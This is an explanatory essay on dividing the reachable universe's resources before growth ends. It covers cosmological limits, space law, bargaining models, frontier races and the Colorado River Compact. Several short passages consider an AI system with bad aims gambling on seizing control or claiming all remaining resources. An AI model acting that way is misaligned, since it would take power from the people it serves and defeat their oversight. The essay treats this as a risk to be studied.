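# Dividing cosmic resources in advance to prevent later conflict

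## What there is to divide, and why its growth ends

An early allocation of cosmic resources is an agreement, made while usable resources are still growing, about who will own which part of them later. It is meant to prevent conflict. A civilisation spreading out from Earth could keep adding new stars for a very long time, and during that time every party could grow richer without taking anything from the others. That period has to end because the matter and energy within reach are finite, and from then on one party can gain only what another loses. Some writers would give every living person an equal claim, others would create property rights over galaxies, and others would reserve a part for humanity beside more powerful AI systems. All of these proposals depend on the physical claim that the stock is finite, and all start from a legal position in which nobody owns any of these resources.

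### How far anything from Earth can get

Nothing travels faster than light, and the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. A probe is an uncrewed, self-copying spacecraft that settles a star system and can launch more probes. If it were sent to another group, its target would recede during the flight, and some targets recede too fast for anything to reach. Gravity holds the galaxies within a group together, so the 55 or so galaxies of the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way, will stay within reach of one another while everything outside the group drifts away.

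The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates where the boundary lies. Let $a(t)$ be the scale of space at time $t$ relative to its scale today. In a short time $dt$ light covers a distance $c\,dt$, but on a map drawn at today's scale that stretch counts for only $c\,dt/a(t)$, because space has grown in the meantime. Adding up all the stretches from now to the infinite future gives the farthest point on the map that anything leaving now could reach:

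$$R_{max} = \int_{now}^{\infty} \frac{c\,dt}{a(t)} \approx 16.5 \text{ billion light years}$$

In the long run, the scale factor $a(t)$ doubles about every 12 billion years, so each further billion years of flight covers less comoving distance than the one before, and the total approaches a finite limit. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion light-years from the same integral.

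Ord calculates that about 17.5 billion galaxies lie inside this sphere, which he rounds to 20 billion because galaxy counts are uncertain. These are under 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe. He estimates that the sphere contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a space telescope's long-exposure photograph of a tiny patch of sky, have already crossed the boundary, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

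The sphere is an upper limit on the reachable universe, which consists of all the galaxies that probes sent from Earth could still reach. Slower probes get less far, and the volume they can reach shrinks with the cube of the distance. Probes averaging half the speed of light can reach an eighth of the galaxies, about 2.5 billion, and those averaging a tenth of light speed can reach a thousandth, or 20 million. Range also depends on refuelling, because the expansion of space slows a coasting probe. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reports that a probe launched once at half light speed gets about 1.2 billion parsecs (4 billion light years), while one that keeps stopping to re-accelerate gets nearly twice as far, giving it access to almost seven times the volume.

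Any figure for each person's share of galaxies depends on an assumed travel speed. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so at the speed of light, the upper limit, each would get about 2.4 galaxies, containing at least 120 billion stars. At half that speed, three people would share a galaxy, and at a tenth of light speed, about 400 would.

The boundary also moves inward by about one light year every year. For a sphere of radius 16.5 billion light years, that removes one part in 5 billion of the volume annually, or roughly three galaxies. A person's equal share would lose somewhere between 20 and 2,000 stars a year. Ord tabulates what waiting costs:

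| Delay before setting out | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the Local Group |

Ord argues that losing three galaxies a year is no reason to rush, because a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the probes faster, or the whole venture safer, by one part in 5 billion. Physics therefore leaves ample time to negotiate. Any pressure to hurry comes from rivals who might launch first.

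### If dark energy is not constant

These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. That assumption looks less secure now than when Ord wrote. Three years of measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps the positions of galaxies, favour dark energy that changes over time. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fits these and other data with a model in which dark energy has recently weakened, and finds a 93.8 per cent probability that the expansion will eventually reverse into a collapse. That probability depends on this one model and its starting assumptions, and in the model's best-fitting version the universe does not collapse. With the first-year DESI data, most of the evidence for change vanished when Gialamas and colleagues left out 194 nearby supernovae. But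 the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey also do not quite fit the standard theory, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). The expansion is still accelerating, according to Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*.

The boundary exists only if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. *Does Early Dark Energy Absorb the DESI Late-Time Dynamics Signal?* (2026) raises the possibility that the acceleration will weaken and stop if the trend in the DESI data continues. *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026) describes a model in which the acceleration does stop and light can eventually cross any distance, so no galaxy is permanently out of reach.

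Ord doubts that the stock would then be infinite. Most matter may well decay before a traveller could reach it. And in a universe without travel limits, an expanding civilisation would eventually meet others on every side, leaving each with a finite share. A collapsing universe has a different limit, because everything in it ends by a certain date. So the figure of 20 billion galaxies could be badly wrong, but the claim that the stock is finite, on which the case for dividing it depends, is more secure.

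### The stock and the part in use

The stock of cosmic resources is everything in the reachable universe. Nobody can add to it, and it shrinks a little each year. Only the part in use, which is whatever someone has settled or harnessed, can grow. People who respond to talk of division with the natural reply that the pie is growing, so there is no need to quarrel over slices, are confusing the part in use with the stock.

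By Ord's figures, humanity commands about 12 trillion watts, and the stars of the reachable universe give off about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, roughly 3 × 10³³ times as much. That leaves room for about 111 doublings. If power use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would match the whole output of the Sun in a little over 1,000 years and that of all the reachable stars in about 2,600.

The 2,600-year figure is impossible, because light travels only 2,600 light years in that time and the galaxy is some 100,000 light years wide. Once an economy has taken up the resources nearby, it can add more only as fast as its frontier moves outward. A frontier moving at constant speed encloses a volume that grows as the cube of the elapsed time $t$, so the yearly growth rate is $3/t$, which is 0.03 per cent after 10,000 years of expansion and 0.0003 per cent after a million. By the standards of anyone who plans in centuries,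 growth in territory becomes negligible long before it stops, since settlement at close to light speed would take 30 billion years to reach half the available galaxies and 100 billion to reach 99 per cent.

Invention is the other source of growth. Total output is the quantity of resources in use multiplied by the output from each unit, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of the two growth rates. Better technology could greatly increase the output from each unit. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent. About 98 per cent of all matter is dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to use either. But no process can extract more energy than the mass contains, so growth through invention also has a limit. Technological maturity is the state in which nearly all useful technology has been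 found and output can no longer grow through invention. Sandberg's benchmark for a mature civilisation is that it can perform and automate every activity observed in nature and convert mass freely into energy.

Growth ends when settlement is complete and technology is mature. Either one alone leaves a way to get richer without taking from a neighbour.

A mature civilisation might still be able to increase its output by saving its energy for later, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures and the universe is cooling. On Ord's figures, a given store of energy might support a trillion times as much computation in 500 billion years as it would today, if no other limit intervened. The gains from waiting would end after about 1.4 trillion years, when the temperature reaches its floor. Other physicists have questioned the scheme. Even if it works, I would not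 count it as a reprieve from conflict, because it requires keeping a vast store of unused energy that others could take.

### What the parties could still fight over

Once growth has ended, holdings are zero-sum, since an extra galaxy for one party means one fewer for another. But welfare need not be zero-sum, because parties who want different things can still gain from trade.

The expansion of the universe will eventually confine any conflict over resources to individual groups and clusters of galaxies. After about 150 billion years, each will be cut off from the rest, and no army could cross between them. Until then, civilizations in neighbouring groups could still attack one another. Expansion won't end the danger within a group or cluster, and the larger clusters hold a thousand galaxies or more, with small stars that burn for trillions of years.

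Distance also limits what anyone can find out. Suppose probes travel at a fraction $v$ of light speed. A trip to distance $r$ uses up $r/v$ of the 16.6-billion-light-year limit, $R_{max}$, and a signal home uses another $r$, so a settlement can report back only if $r$ is at most $vR_{max}/(1+v)$. The farthest settlements lie at $vR_{max}$, so the fraction of the settled volume that can ever report back to Earth is $1/(1+v)^3$. *A causal limit to communication* calculates that half the final territory is out of contact if probes travel at 26 per cent of light speed. Near light speed, that share rises to seven-eighths. An owner on Earth could hold a claim to a galaxy there and never learn whether anyone had respected it.

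It is debatable whether there would be much fighting. Sandberg assumes that nobody can gain by seizing a claimed resource, because the holder could destroy it first and leave the invader with less than it started with. The assumption fails if the invader wants something other than resources, and the threat of destruction does not protect a party that never got hold of its share.

### Who the parties might be

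The galaxies could be divided among persons, states, companies or AI systems, and the choice of recipients matters as much as the arithmetic. If 20 billion galaxies were split equally among some 193 states, each state would get about 100 million. Tuvalu would then have around 10,000 galaxies per inhabitant, while India would have one for every 14 inhabitants.

AI systems are on the list because they may have interests of their own and because they may make the question arise sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and could lead to superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. The paper lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the consequences,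 and recommends early work on the rights of digital beings and on a legal framework for property claims in space.

### The law in 2026

No one holds recognised title to a star. The governing text is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which has more than 110 parties. Article II bars nations from appropriating outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means".

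The treaty doesn't define "appropriation", which has led to a long dispute over whether a company may own what it digs up. *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler, 2025) describes the positions. The United States holds that Article II forbids owning the Moon but permits owning rocks taken from it. Its Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 gives American nationals the right to possess, transport, use and sell resources they recover in space. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, and in 2020 NASA signed contracts to buy lunar soil from companies including Japan's ispace and its Luxembourg subsidiary. Some states and legal scholars consider such laws incompatible with the treaty. Others accept extraction but want sharing of the proceeds to be compulsory.

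The Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to settle the matter by treaty and would have extended the ban to extracted resources, but only a handful of states ratified it, none of them a spacefaring power. The American reading has instead spread through the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for lunar exploration that the United States launched with partner countries in 2020. The Accords treat extraction as compatible with Article II. They had 59 signatories when Sandler wrote in December 2025, and Vietnam became the 78th in October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). But signatures on a voluntary text do not make law, and Sandler doubts that the major powers would accept even an established custom as binding when it went against their interests.

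The distinction between owning a celestial body and owning the resources extracted from it works for lunar soil. It would mean little if a probe could take apart an entire star system for materials, because the extracted resources would then be the system. A state could comply with the American reading of Article II while letting its companies consume one star after another, as long as it claimed title to none of them. Legal scholars have proposed replacing Article II with a method for allocating celestial bodies, or replacing the whole treaty with one that assigns property rights, but neither idea has won serious support from governments.

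## The argument for dividing before growth ends

Since nobody owns a star and the law offers no way to acquire one, the parties could simply wait and see who gets the galaxies. The case against waiting has five premises:

1. Every party can become enormously richer than it is now.
2. An extra unit of resources is worth less to a party the more it already has.
3. Fighting for a larger share puts the whole gain at risk.
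4. Nobody yet owns the stock, so nobody has to surrender anything to reach a division.
5. Nobody is yet sure who will be strongest.

If all five premises hold, each party should prefer agreeing now on a guaranteed share to a contest later. The premises about gain, diminishing value and risk are reasons to share at any date, but only those about ownership and uncertainty are reasons to do it early.

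### Drexler's model

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) argues for sharing with a model of two parties that each hold 0.5 of a total of 1. If the total grows by half, to 1.5, and one party takes 90 per cent of it, that party has 1.35 and the other has 0.15, less than a third of what it started with. Growth on this scale still gives the parties strong reason to fight over their shares.

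If the total grows to 1,000 instead, the party left with a tenth of it has 100, which is 200 times its original holding. That party breaks even at fivefold growth, when a tenth of the total equals the 0.5 that each party began with. With any more growth, both parties have more than they started with, even under a very greedy division.

Drexler assumes that the value a party places on its holding grows with the logarithm of the amount, so every doubling counts the same. Going from 0.5 to 500 takes about ten doublings, and seizing the other party's 500 adds one more. A party that can have half the total in peace would therefore increase its gain by only about a tenth if it took everything. Trying to do so would also provoke resistance. Because "greed brings risk", as Drexler puts it, a party does best to aim for a division the others find reasonably fair. He calls the set of outcomes in which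 everyone gains enormously "Paretotopia", after the economic term "Pareto improvement", which means a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

The premise that everyone can gain hugely seems physically sound. The reachable stars put out 3 × 10³³ times as much power as humanity now uses, and a thousandfold increase is tiny by comparison. Much smaller growth would already make generosity more affordable. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) calculate that once the economy had grown 50 to 75 times (about six doublings), 5 per cent of world output could pay every person $40,000 a year. They argue that in an extreme case it might hardly matter whether a super-rich state gave away 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent of its income, as long as it gave something.

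But a larger total does not make each person richer if the number of claimants grows just as fast, a possibility that Drexler's example leaves out by keeping the number of parties at two. Bostrom and his co-authors warn that digital minds could copy themselves so quickly that average income falls close to subsistence, and they want a population policy in place beforehand.

His model also works only if the party with 100 is safe from the party with 900. Drexler recognizes this, observing that people object to others' wealth largely because the wealthy tend to use it at their expense. He says that good enough defensive systems could protect a small holder from a large one. In a written version from 2024, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he states this conclusion but leaves the argument for it to other work. This is a major omission, because without security the smaller party keeps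 its 100 only as long as the larger one permits.

### What a fight is worth

Drexler does not say how likely victory would have to be before a grab became worthwhile, but his numbers are enough to work it out. Suppose that peace gives a party 500, victory gives it 1,000, and defeat throws it back to the 0.5 it had before growth began. If $u$ is the value it puts on a holding, it prefers to fight only when its chance of winning exceeds

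$$p^* = \frac{u(\text{peace}) - u(\text{defeat})}{u(\text{victory}) - u(\text{defeat})}$$

With logarithmic utility, a party would fight rather than split evenly only if its chance of taking everything were above $\log(1000)/\log(2000)$, or about 91 per cent. A party with a 90 per cent chance would still settle for half. With linear utility, where 1,000 is worth twice as much as 500, the threshold is about 50 per cent, so any clear favourite would rather fight.

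The formula does not include the date. Two parties who already hold 500 each in a universe that has stopped growing face the same 91 per cent threshold, if victory would still bring 1,000 and defeat would still leave 0.5. The end of growth does not by itself make war more attractive to them, because they have just as much to lose even though they can no longer get richer peacefully.

The threshold depends on how much a party would lose in defeat. Suppose one party has 400 units where no enemy can reach them, while its rival has no such reserve. If defeated, the protected party would lose only a fifth of its peaceful share, so it would fight with a 24 per cent chance of winning. The rival's position is much worse, since victory would bring it only 600 units and defeat could still ruin it.

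| Situation of the party deciding | Peace | Victory | Defeat | Threshold, logarithmic | Threshold, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe reserves on either side | 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 91% | 50% |
| Only this party has a reserve of 400 | 500 | 1,000 | 400 | 24% | 17% |
| Only the rival has a reserve of 400 | 500 | 600 | 0.5 | 97% | 83% |
| Both have reserves of 400 | 500 | 600 | 400 | 55% | 50% |

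Growth affects this calculation only by changing what each party gets from winning, losing or sharing peacefully. Suppose the loser always keeps its original 0.5 and the winner takes the rest. With logarithmic utility, a party then needs about a 58 per cent chance of winning to prefer fighting if total resources grow by 50 per cent, and about 91 per cent if they grow a thousandfold. The threshold rises because defeat means a larger loss when the total is larger. But a loser might not fall all the way back to its original holdings. That depends on weapons, distance and how much a victor can seize, and growth will not deter a party that expects to lose little.

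Drexler still has a reason to think the date matters, though it falls outside his own model. In a note to the 2024 version, he imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year and faces two choices, one between staying at $100,000 and rising to $200,000, and the other between rising to $100 million and rising to $200 million. On a logarithmic scale the two differences are equal, yet most people would care far more about the first. So the second half of the universe may seem unimportant today but very important to someone who already owns the first half. Drexler therefore insists that the parties make one decision covering the whole expansion, since a series of small decisions along the way would not have the same effect. This psychological claim may be sound, but it also means that the people who sign would be relying on a preference their successors may not share, which is an argument for delay.

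### Parties who would take the gamble

The main objection to this argument is that some parties do not value resources logarithmically, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would. Someone who wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible will regard twice as many galaxies as twice as good, because they can support twice as many happy lives. Someone who wants to live as long as possible, and needs a fixed amount of energy for each year, will likewise regard twice as much energy as twice as good.

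*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* argues that an AI system with many aims will want all the remaining resources if even one of those aims can never be fully satisfied. This is right, but it doesn't settle whether the system would risk a fight to get them. A party with logarithmic utility also always wants more, yet it would refuse to fight even with a 90 per cent chance of winning.

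Mixed motives are more worrying. For example, a party's utility might be the natural logarithm of its holding plus a thousandth of the holding, so that the linear part is almost negligible when the holding is small. If defeat would leave the party with 0.5 and the total is 1,000, it needs an 86 per cent chance of winning to prefer a fight to an even split. If the total is a million, it needs only 51 per cent, because the logarithmic part has roughly doubled while the linear part has grown a thousandfold. A person who mostly wants a comfortable life but cares slightly about filling the universe with happy people might behave this way once comfort was assured. The premise that everyone can gain hugely therefore weakens the premise that extra resources matter less and less.

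A party with linear utility can still have reason to share, though. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), argues that the United States should be willing to share the benefits of superintelligence with China, because 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. With Drexler's numbers, a party with logarithmic utility would value the gamble about as much as a guaranteed 219 units, while the deal would give it 800. A party with linear utility would value the two equally, so even small losses from fighting would make the deal better. If war destroyed a fifth of everything, the stronger party could expect 640 units from fighting and its opponent 160, which leaves 200 units for them to bargain over.

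So parties with linear utility can still agree, but each party's share will be close to its odds of winning. A favourite with an 80 per cent chance of winning has no reason to accept half. This is the more serious consequence of linear utility for anyone who hopes that an early allocation will treat the weak generously.

Parties who care about rank are harder to satisfy. If two rivals care only about which of them has more, and each counts a tie as half a victory, the threshold is 50 per cent whether the total is 1 or 1,000. Drexler answers that growth can make everyone richer without changing the present ranking. In his example, the billionaires build starships and the global poor "only have orbital spacecraft". This may satisfy people who want to keep their place, but not two powers that each want to be first. Drexler concedes in the 2024 version that the desire for power over others remains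 a problem.

Developers may have some choice over AI systems' attitudes to risk. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse, so that even a system with bad aims would prefer a modest guaranteed payment to a gamble on seizing control. He compares this with rich democracies, where rebellions are rare because people have too much to lose. But the training would have to shape the system's attitude to risk successfully even though it had failed to give the system good aims.

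### Why early rather than late

Cosmic resources are unusually easy to agree to divide because nobody owns them yet. Land reform has to take fields from somebody, but a state that gives up its claim to half the galaxies today loses nothing it has ever used.

But unowned resources are also easy to grab. MacAskill points out that the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could use unclaimed resources in the solar system to make that lead permanent. It could outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone, which would contradict the premise that grabbing resources means fighting for them. The leader would not risk defeat, and by the time the others saw it as an aggressor, they might be too weak to resist.

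The strongest reason to divide resources early is uncertainty about who will lead. Bostrom and his co-authors observe that nobody knows when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it, and that most people would benefit from something like insurance while this remains true. They extend the point from wealth to power, since most people would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none.

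Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates this with an example in which the United States and China each hold 10 units today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive advantage and end with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both have logarithmic utility and agree that the United States has a probability $p$ of winning. The United States would therefore accept any guaranteed holding of at least $10^{4p}$ units instead of the gamble, and China would accept at least $10^{4(1-p)}$. At even odds, each would accept as few as 100 units, and an equal split would give each 5,000.

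Whatever is left after both sides have received their minimum is the surplus from making a deal:

$$S(p) = 10{,}000 - 10^{4p} - 10^{4(1-p)}$$

| Chance that the leading side wins | Surplus, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

There is always some deal that both sides prefer to the gamble, but both prefer an even split to the gamble only when $p$ is between about 8 and 92 per cent. Outside that range, the leader wants more than half.

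The surplus also shrinks, on average, as time passes. If both sides estimate the odds sensibly, they cannot predict which way their estimates will move, because they would already have adjusted for it. But the curve $S(p)$ bends downwards, so a move towards even odds adds less to the surplus than an equally large move away from them removes. Forethought concludes that delay lowers the expected surplus whatever the starting odds. The weaker side should want to settle quickly, while the leader has some reason to hold out. In principle, the weaker side can offer the leader a bigger share to compensate for signing now.

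The calculation supports signing before the race is nearly decided, but it gives little reason to sign this year rather than a few years from now. If the odds move from even to 70–30, the surplus falls only from 98 to about 94 per cent of all resources, and at 80–20 it is still 84 per cent. Most of the loss comes after one side has become an overwhelming favourite. For anyone who thinks that AI could turn an even race into a 99–1 race within months, the same figures are a reason to hurry.

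The model also assumes that the two sides agree about the odds, but rivals often don't. If each thought itself 95 per cent likely to win, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no division could satisfy both. The argument therefore depends on the parties recognising that they don't know who will be strongest.

A group with a large early advantage can still lose, which is a reason for it to be humble. Sandberg works through a race to a destination 200 light years away. One group has 80 per cent of the solar system's resources and sends probes at 83 per cent of light speed, which arrive after 240 years. The other group can manage only 55 per cent of light speed and would need 361 years. But if the slower group first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it arrives after 214 years. The first group could have done the same, and Sandberg treats its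 failure to do so as a major strategic mistake.

All of these calculations take it for granted that the winner will keep the bargain after it has become strong enough to ignore it.

### If nobody divides the stock

The value of an agreement depends on what would happen without one. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) gives the bleakest account of that alternative in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled star systems, so each goes to whoever arrives first. He also assumes that colonies want different things and are free to pursue them, and that expansion continues long enough for the fastest expanders to dominate the frontier.

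Suppose a frontier colony can launch $N$ probes, and that on average one in $A$ survives the journey. Each colony then founds an average of $G = N/A$ new ones. If $G$ is greater than 1, a colony can trade some of that growth for speed by launching sooner or sending its probes further. Colonies that do so pull ahead, and their descendants become the new frontier. This continues until $G$ falls to 1, when a colony at the leading edge spends everything on moving forward and an average of only one of its probes survives to settle.

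Competition also rewards putting far more resources into each probe to make it tougher. In Hanson's model, a trillion ordinary probes are worth the same as a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate twice as far again. Colonies that fall behind try to catch up instead of building anything lasting. Hanson compares the settlers to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, because they use up whatever supports rapid growth and abandon the rest.

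Hanson wrote the paper to help explain why the sky looks empty, and its results apply far from the starting point, after many generations of colonies. He leaves property rights and coordination among colonies for further work. Ten years later, Hanson (2008) argued in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour "during a crucial era". On that view, the wildfire happens if they fail to coordinate.

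Sandberg doubts that a race would burn so much. Hanson's settlers make short hops between stars, which gives selection many generations to act. But Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong had earlier described probes that fly directly from one solar system to all the reachable galaxies, and then spread to the stars inside them, in only a few generations. By Sandberg's figures, the mass and energy of just one solar system would be enough to send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes towards every star in the reachable universe at 96 per cent of the speed of light. Dust and radiation also limit how fast a probe can safely go, so beyond some point a racer cannot gain speed by burning more stars.

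A party racing to claim stars does not have to give up its other aims. Instructions for what to do with a star after the race would add almost nothing to a probe's mass, and digital copying can keep them intact through many generations of probes. The reachable universe is too small for a slight loss of speed to give a rival a decisive lead, though in an endless universe the faster party could eventually surround the slower one. A patient party could therefore race as hard as anyone and begin using its stars once it could expand no further.

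If Sandberg is right, the greater danger of having no division is that one group will be shut out. When two groups at technological maturity start from the same place at the same time, and each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources wins everything. It sends probes of the same mass to the same destinations and uses its extra energy to make them slightly faster. A group with 49 per cent of the resources could end up with none of the galaxies. The weaker group knows this, so it has a motive to launch in secret before the stronger one is ready.

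Once both sides' probes have reached the maximum safe speed, each side can improve its chance of arriving first only by sending more of them, which can consume any quantity of resources. Fear of losing a star could also lead its owner to use it up quickly. Sandberg estimates that using resources too early could waste a factor of 10³⁰, although this relies on the disputed scheme of saving energy until the universe has cooled. He also expects coordination to become unenforceable over large distances, so settlers who lose contact before agreeing on good ground rules could still cause major waste.

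## What a share can be a share of

An early agreement to divide the reachable universe has to specify the unit of measurement and whether each party is promised a percentage or a fixed amount. Two parties who agree to a 60–40 split can still disagree about what it means, because 60 per cent of the galaxies may not contain 60 per cent of the energy. A promise of 12 billion galaxies could not be kept if probes turned out to reach only 10 billion, whereas a promise of 60 per cent could.

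### Four forms of claim

A fixed amount is a claim to a stated quantity, whatever the total turns out to be. A fixed fraction is a claim to a stated percentage of that total. A territorial claim names particular objects, such as one galaxy. A guaranteed minimum sets the smallest holding a party can be left with, without specifying how the rest is divided.

The form of the claim determines who loses if the parties misjudge the total. Suppose A and B expect to reach 20 billion galaxies. They base A's claim on that estimate and leave the rest to B. But their probes average only 80 per cent of light speed, which roughly halves the reachable volume and leaves 10.2 billion galaxies within reach.

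| A's claim | A expected (billions) | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of 8 billion | 8 | 8 | 2.2 |
| Fixed fraction of 40% | 8 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Territorial claim to the nearest 8 billion | 8 | 8 | 2.2 |
| Territorial claim to the farthest 8 billion | 8 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Guaranteed minimum of 1 billion | at least 1 | at least 1 | at most 9.2 |

If A has a fixed amount, B bears the whole loss and ends up with less than a fifth of the 12 billion it expected. If each has a fixed fraction, both lose about half. With territorial claims, the loss depends on location, because slow probes still reach the near galaxies but never the far ones. If both parties had fixed amounts, of 8 and 12 billion, the promises would exceed the total by 9.8 billion, and the agreement would have no rule for who gets less.

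The parties would also benefit unequally from good news. If more galaxies came within reach, a party with a fixed amount would gain nothing, while one with a fixed fraction would get that fraction of them. The owner of a named galaxy would gain from a discovery that made the galaxy's contents more useful, such as a way to exploit dark matter, but not from new territory.

A fixed amount is fairly easy to check because the holder only has to count what it has, whereas the holder of a fraction also has to know what everyone else has. Settlers across much of the settled volume may never be able to report back, so nobody on Earth could add up the total. The parties could instead apply the percentage separately within each group of galaxies, where they can observe one another, but they would then be neighbours in every group.

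Breaches of a territorial claim are the most obvious, at least to whoever lives there, and this can help with deterrence. The economist David Friedman, in *Property Rights in Space*, cites Britain's war over the Falkland Islands, which cost more than the islands were worth but showed that Britain would defend its other possessions. He argues that such a policy needs a fairly clear set of claims that everyone recognises. A guaranteed minimum is also easy to check, provided the agreement distinguishes a holder who was robbed from one who used up its own resources.

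All four claims can still mean something after growth ends, but not under every wording. A fixed amount becomes a smaller part of the total only while the economy is growing. A promise of a fixed amount of energy *each year* must eventually fail because stars burn out, but a promise of a fixed stock can last until the holder uses it up. A fraction keeps its meaning as long as the parties agree on what they are dividing. Once separate groups of galaxies have lost contact, a territorial claim to a galaxy in another group is worthless to an owner who has settled nobody there.

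A guaranteed minimum leaves most of the stock open to contest, and if the loser is sure to keep that minimum, fighting over the rest becomes less frightening. In Drexler's example, a party with logarithmic utility prefers fighting to an even split only if its chance of victory is above 91 per cent, but this threshold would fall to 73 per cent if the loser were sure of keeping 100 units. A minimum protects weak parties from ruin, but doesn't by itself give stronger ones a reason to stop fighting over the rest.

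### A river divided by volume

The Colorado River Compact of 1922 is a test of dividing a resource by fixed amounts. It split the river at Lee Ferry, Arizona, between an Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and a Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). Article III, quoted in Johnson (2026), gives each basin the use of 7.5 million acre-feet a year "in perpetuity". An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres, enough to supply two to four houses for a year. The compact allowed the Lower Basin another million acre-feet a year, and a 1944 treaty promised Mexico 1.5 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Management of the Colorado River*.

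| | Million acre-feet a year |
|---|---|
| Upper Basin | 7.5 |
| Lower Basin, with its extra million | 8.5 |
| Mexico | 1.5 |
| Total promised | 17.5 |
| Average flow at Lee Ferry assumed in 1922 | 16.4 |
| Historical average flow | 14.7 |
| Average flow, 2020–24 (provisional) | 11.2 |

The assumed flow in the table comes from Eos' *Fixing the Flawed Colorado River Compact*, and the two measured figures come from The Water Desk's *Fearing ‘catastrophic impacts’ from water cuts, Nevada sues feds over Colorado River*, which also puts the supply assumed for both basins and Mexico at 17.5 million acre-feet. On either figure, the negotiators promised more water than the river has carried on average.

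The commission relied on measurements from a single site near Yuma, hundreds of miles downstream, even though the hydrologist Eugene La Rue had been measuring the river and its tributaries since 1914 and had reached a lower estimate. A generous figure made the deal easier to sign, because every negotiator could take home a larger allotment. Parties dividing the galaxies would face the same temptation to overestimate the speed of their probes.

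The compact also left it unclear who should bear a shortage. It forbids the Upper Basin states to "cause" the flow at Lee Ferry to fall below 75 million acre-feet in any ten years. The Lower Basin reads this as a guaranteed delivery. The Upper Basin replies that it hasn't caused a shortage if the climate has. Ignoring evaporation and the tributaries below Lee Ferry, suppose the river carries 11.2 million acre-feet a year and Mexico takes its 1.5 million first. An equal split would give each basin 4.85 million. If the Lower Basin's 7.5 million comes first, the Upper Basin gets 2.2 million.

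By August 2026, Lake Powell and Lake Mead together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began filling in 1963, according to the Interior Department (2026). On 21 August the department adopted a ten-year framework for managing them. Eos reports that for 2027 and 2028 the framework cuts Arizona's supply by 760,000 acre-feet a year, California's by 440,000 and Nevada's by 50,000, while the Upper Basin states face no mandatory cuts. The law firm Greenberg Traurig puts these cuts at 27.1, 10 and 16.7 per cent of the states' original allocations in *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge*.

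Later cuts could be much deeper. Nevada could lose up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet (Nevada Governor's Office, *Nevada Files Lawsuit Against Department of the Interior Over Colorado River Operations*). The state sued on 24 August, and Arizona asked in October to join the case (Casanova, 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). In early November the federal government was seeking more time to respond to Arizona's challenge (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*). So 104 years after the division, the parties are still in court over who bears the error, even though they have a common government that can impose cuts.

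An essay on the site Water Politics blames today's users rather than the compact. They have consumed about 12.6 million acre-feet a year since 2000, far below the 16.5 million that the basic allotments and the Mexican treaty allow. That is a fair defence of the negotiators, since nobody had to use the full allotment. But 12.6 million is still more than the river has recently carried, and because the allotments were too large, users had no legal reason to limit themselves to the water available.

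Many fisheries avoid this problem by making each quota a percentage of a total catch that regulators reset every year. A fisher with 10 per cent may land 5,000 tonnes when the total is 50,000, and 3,000 tonnes when it falls to 30,000. When New Zealand introduced tradable quotas in 1986, it fixed them in tonnes, so the government had to buy quota back whenever it wanted to reduce the catch. Then scientists found that orange roughy, a slow-growing deep-sea fish, could support only much smaller catches than they had thought, and buying back enough quota looked prohibitively expensive. In 1990 the government converted the quotas to percentages, which moved the risk of a bad estimate from taxpayers to quota holders.

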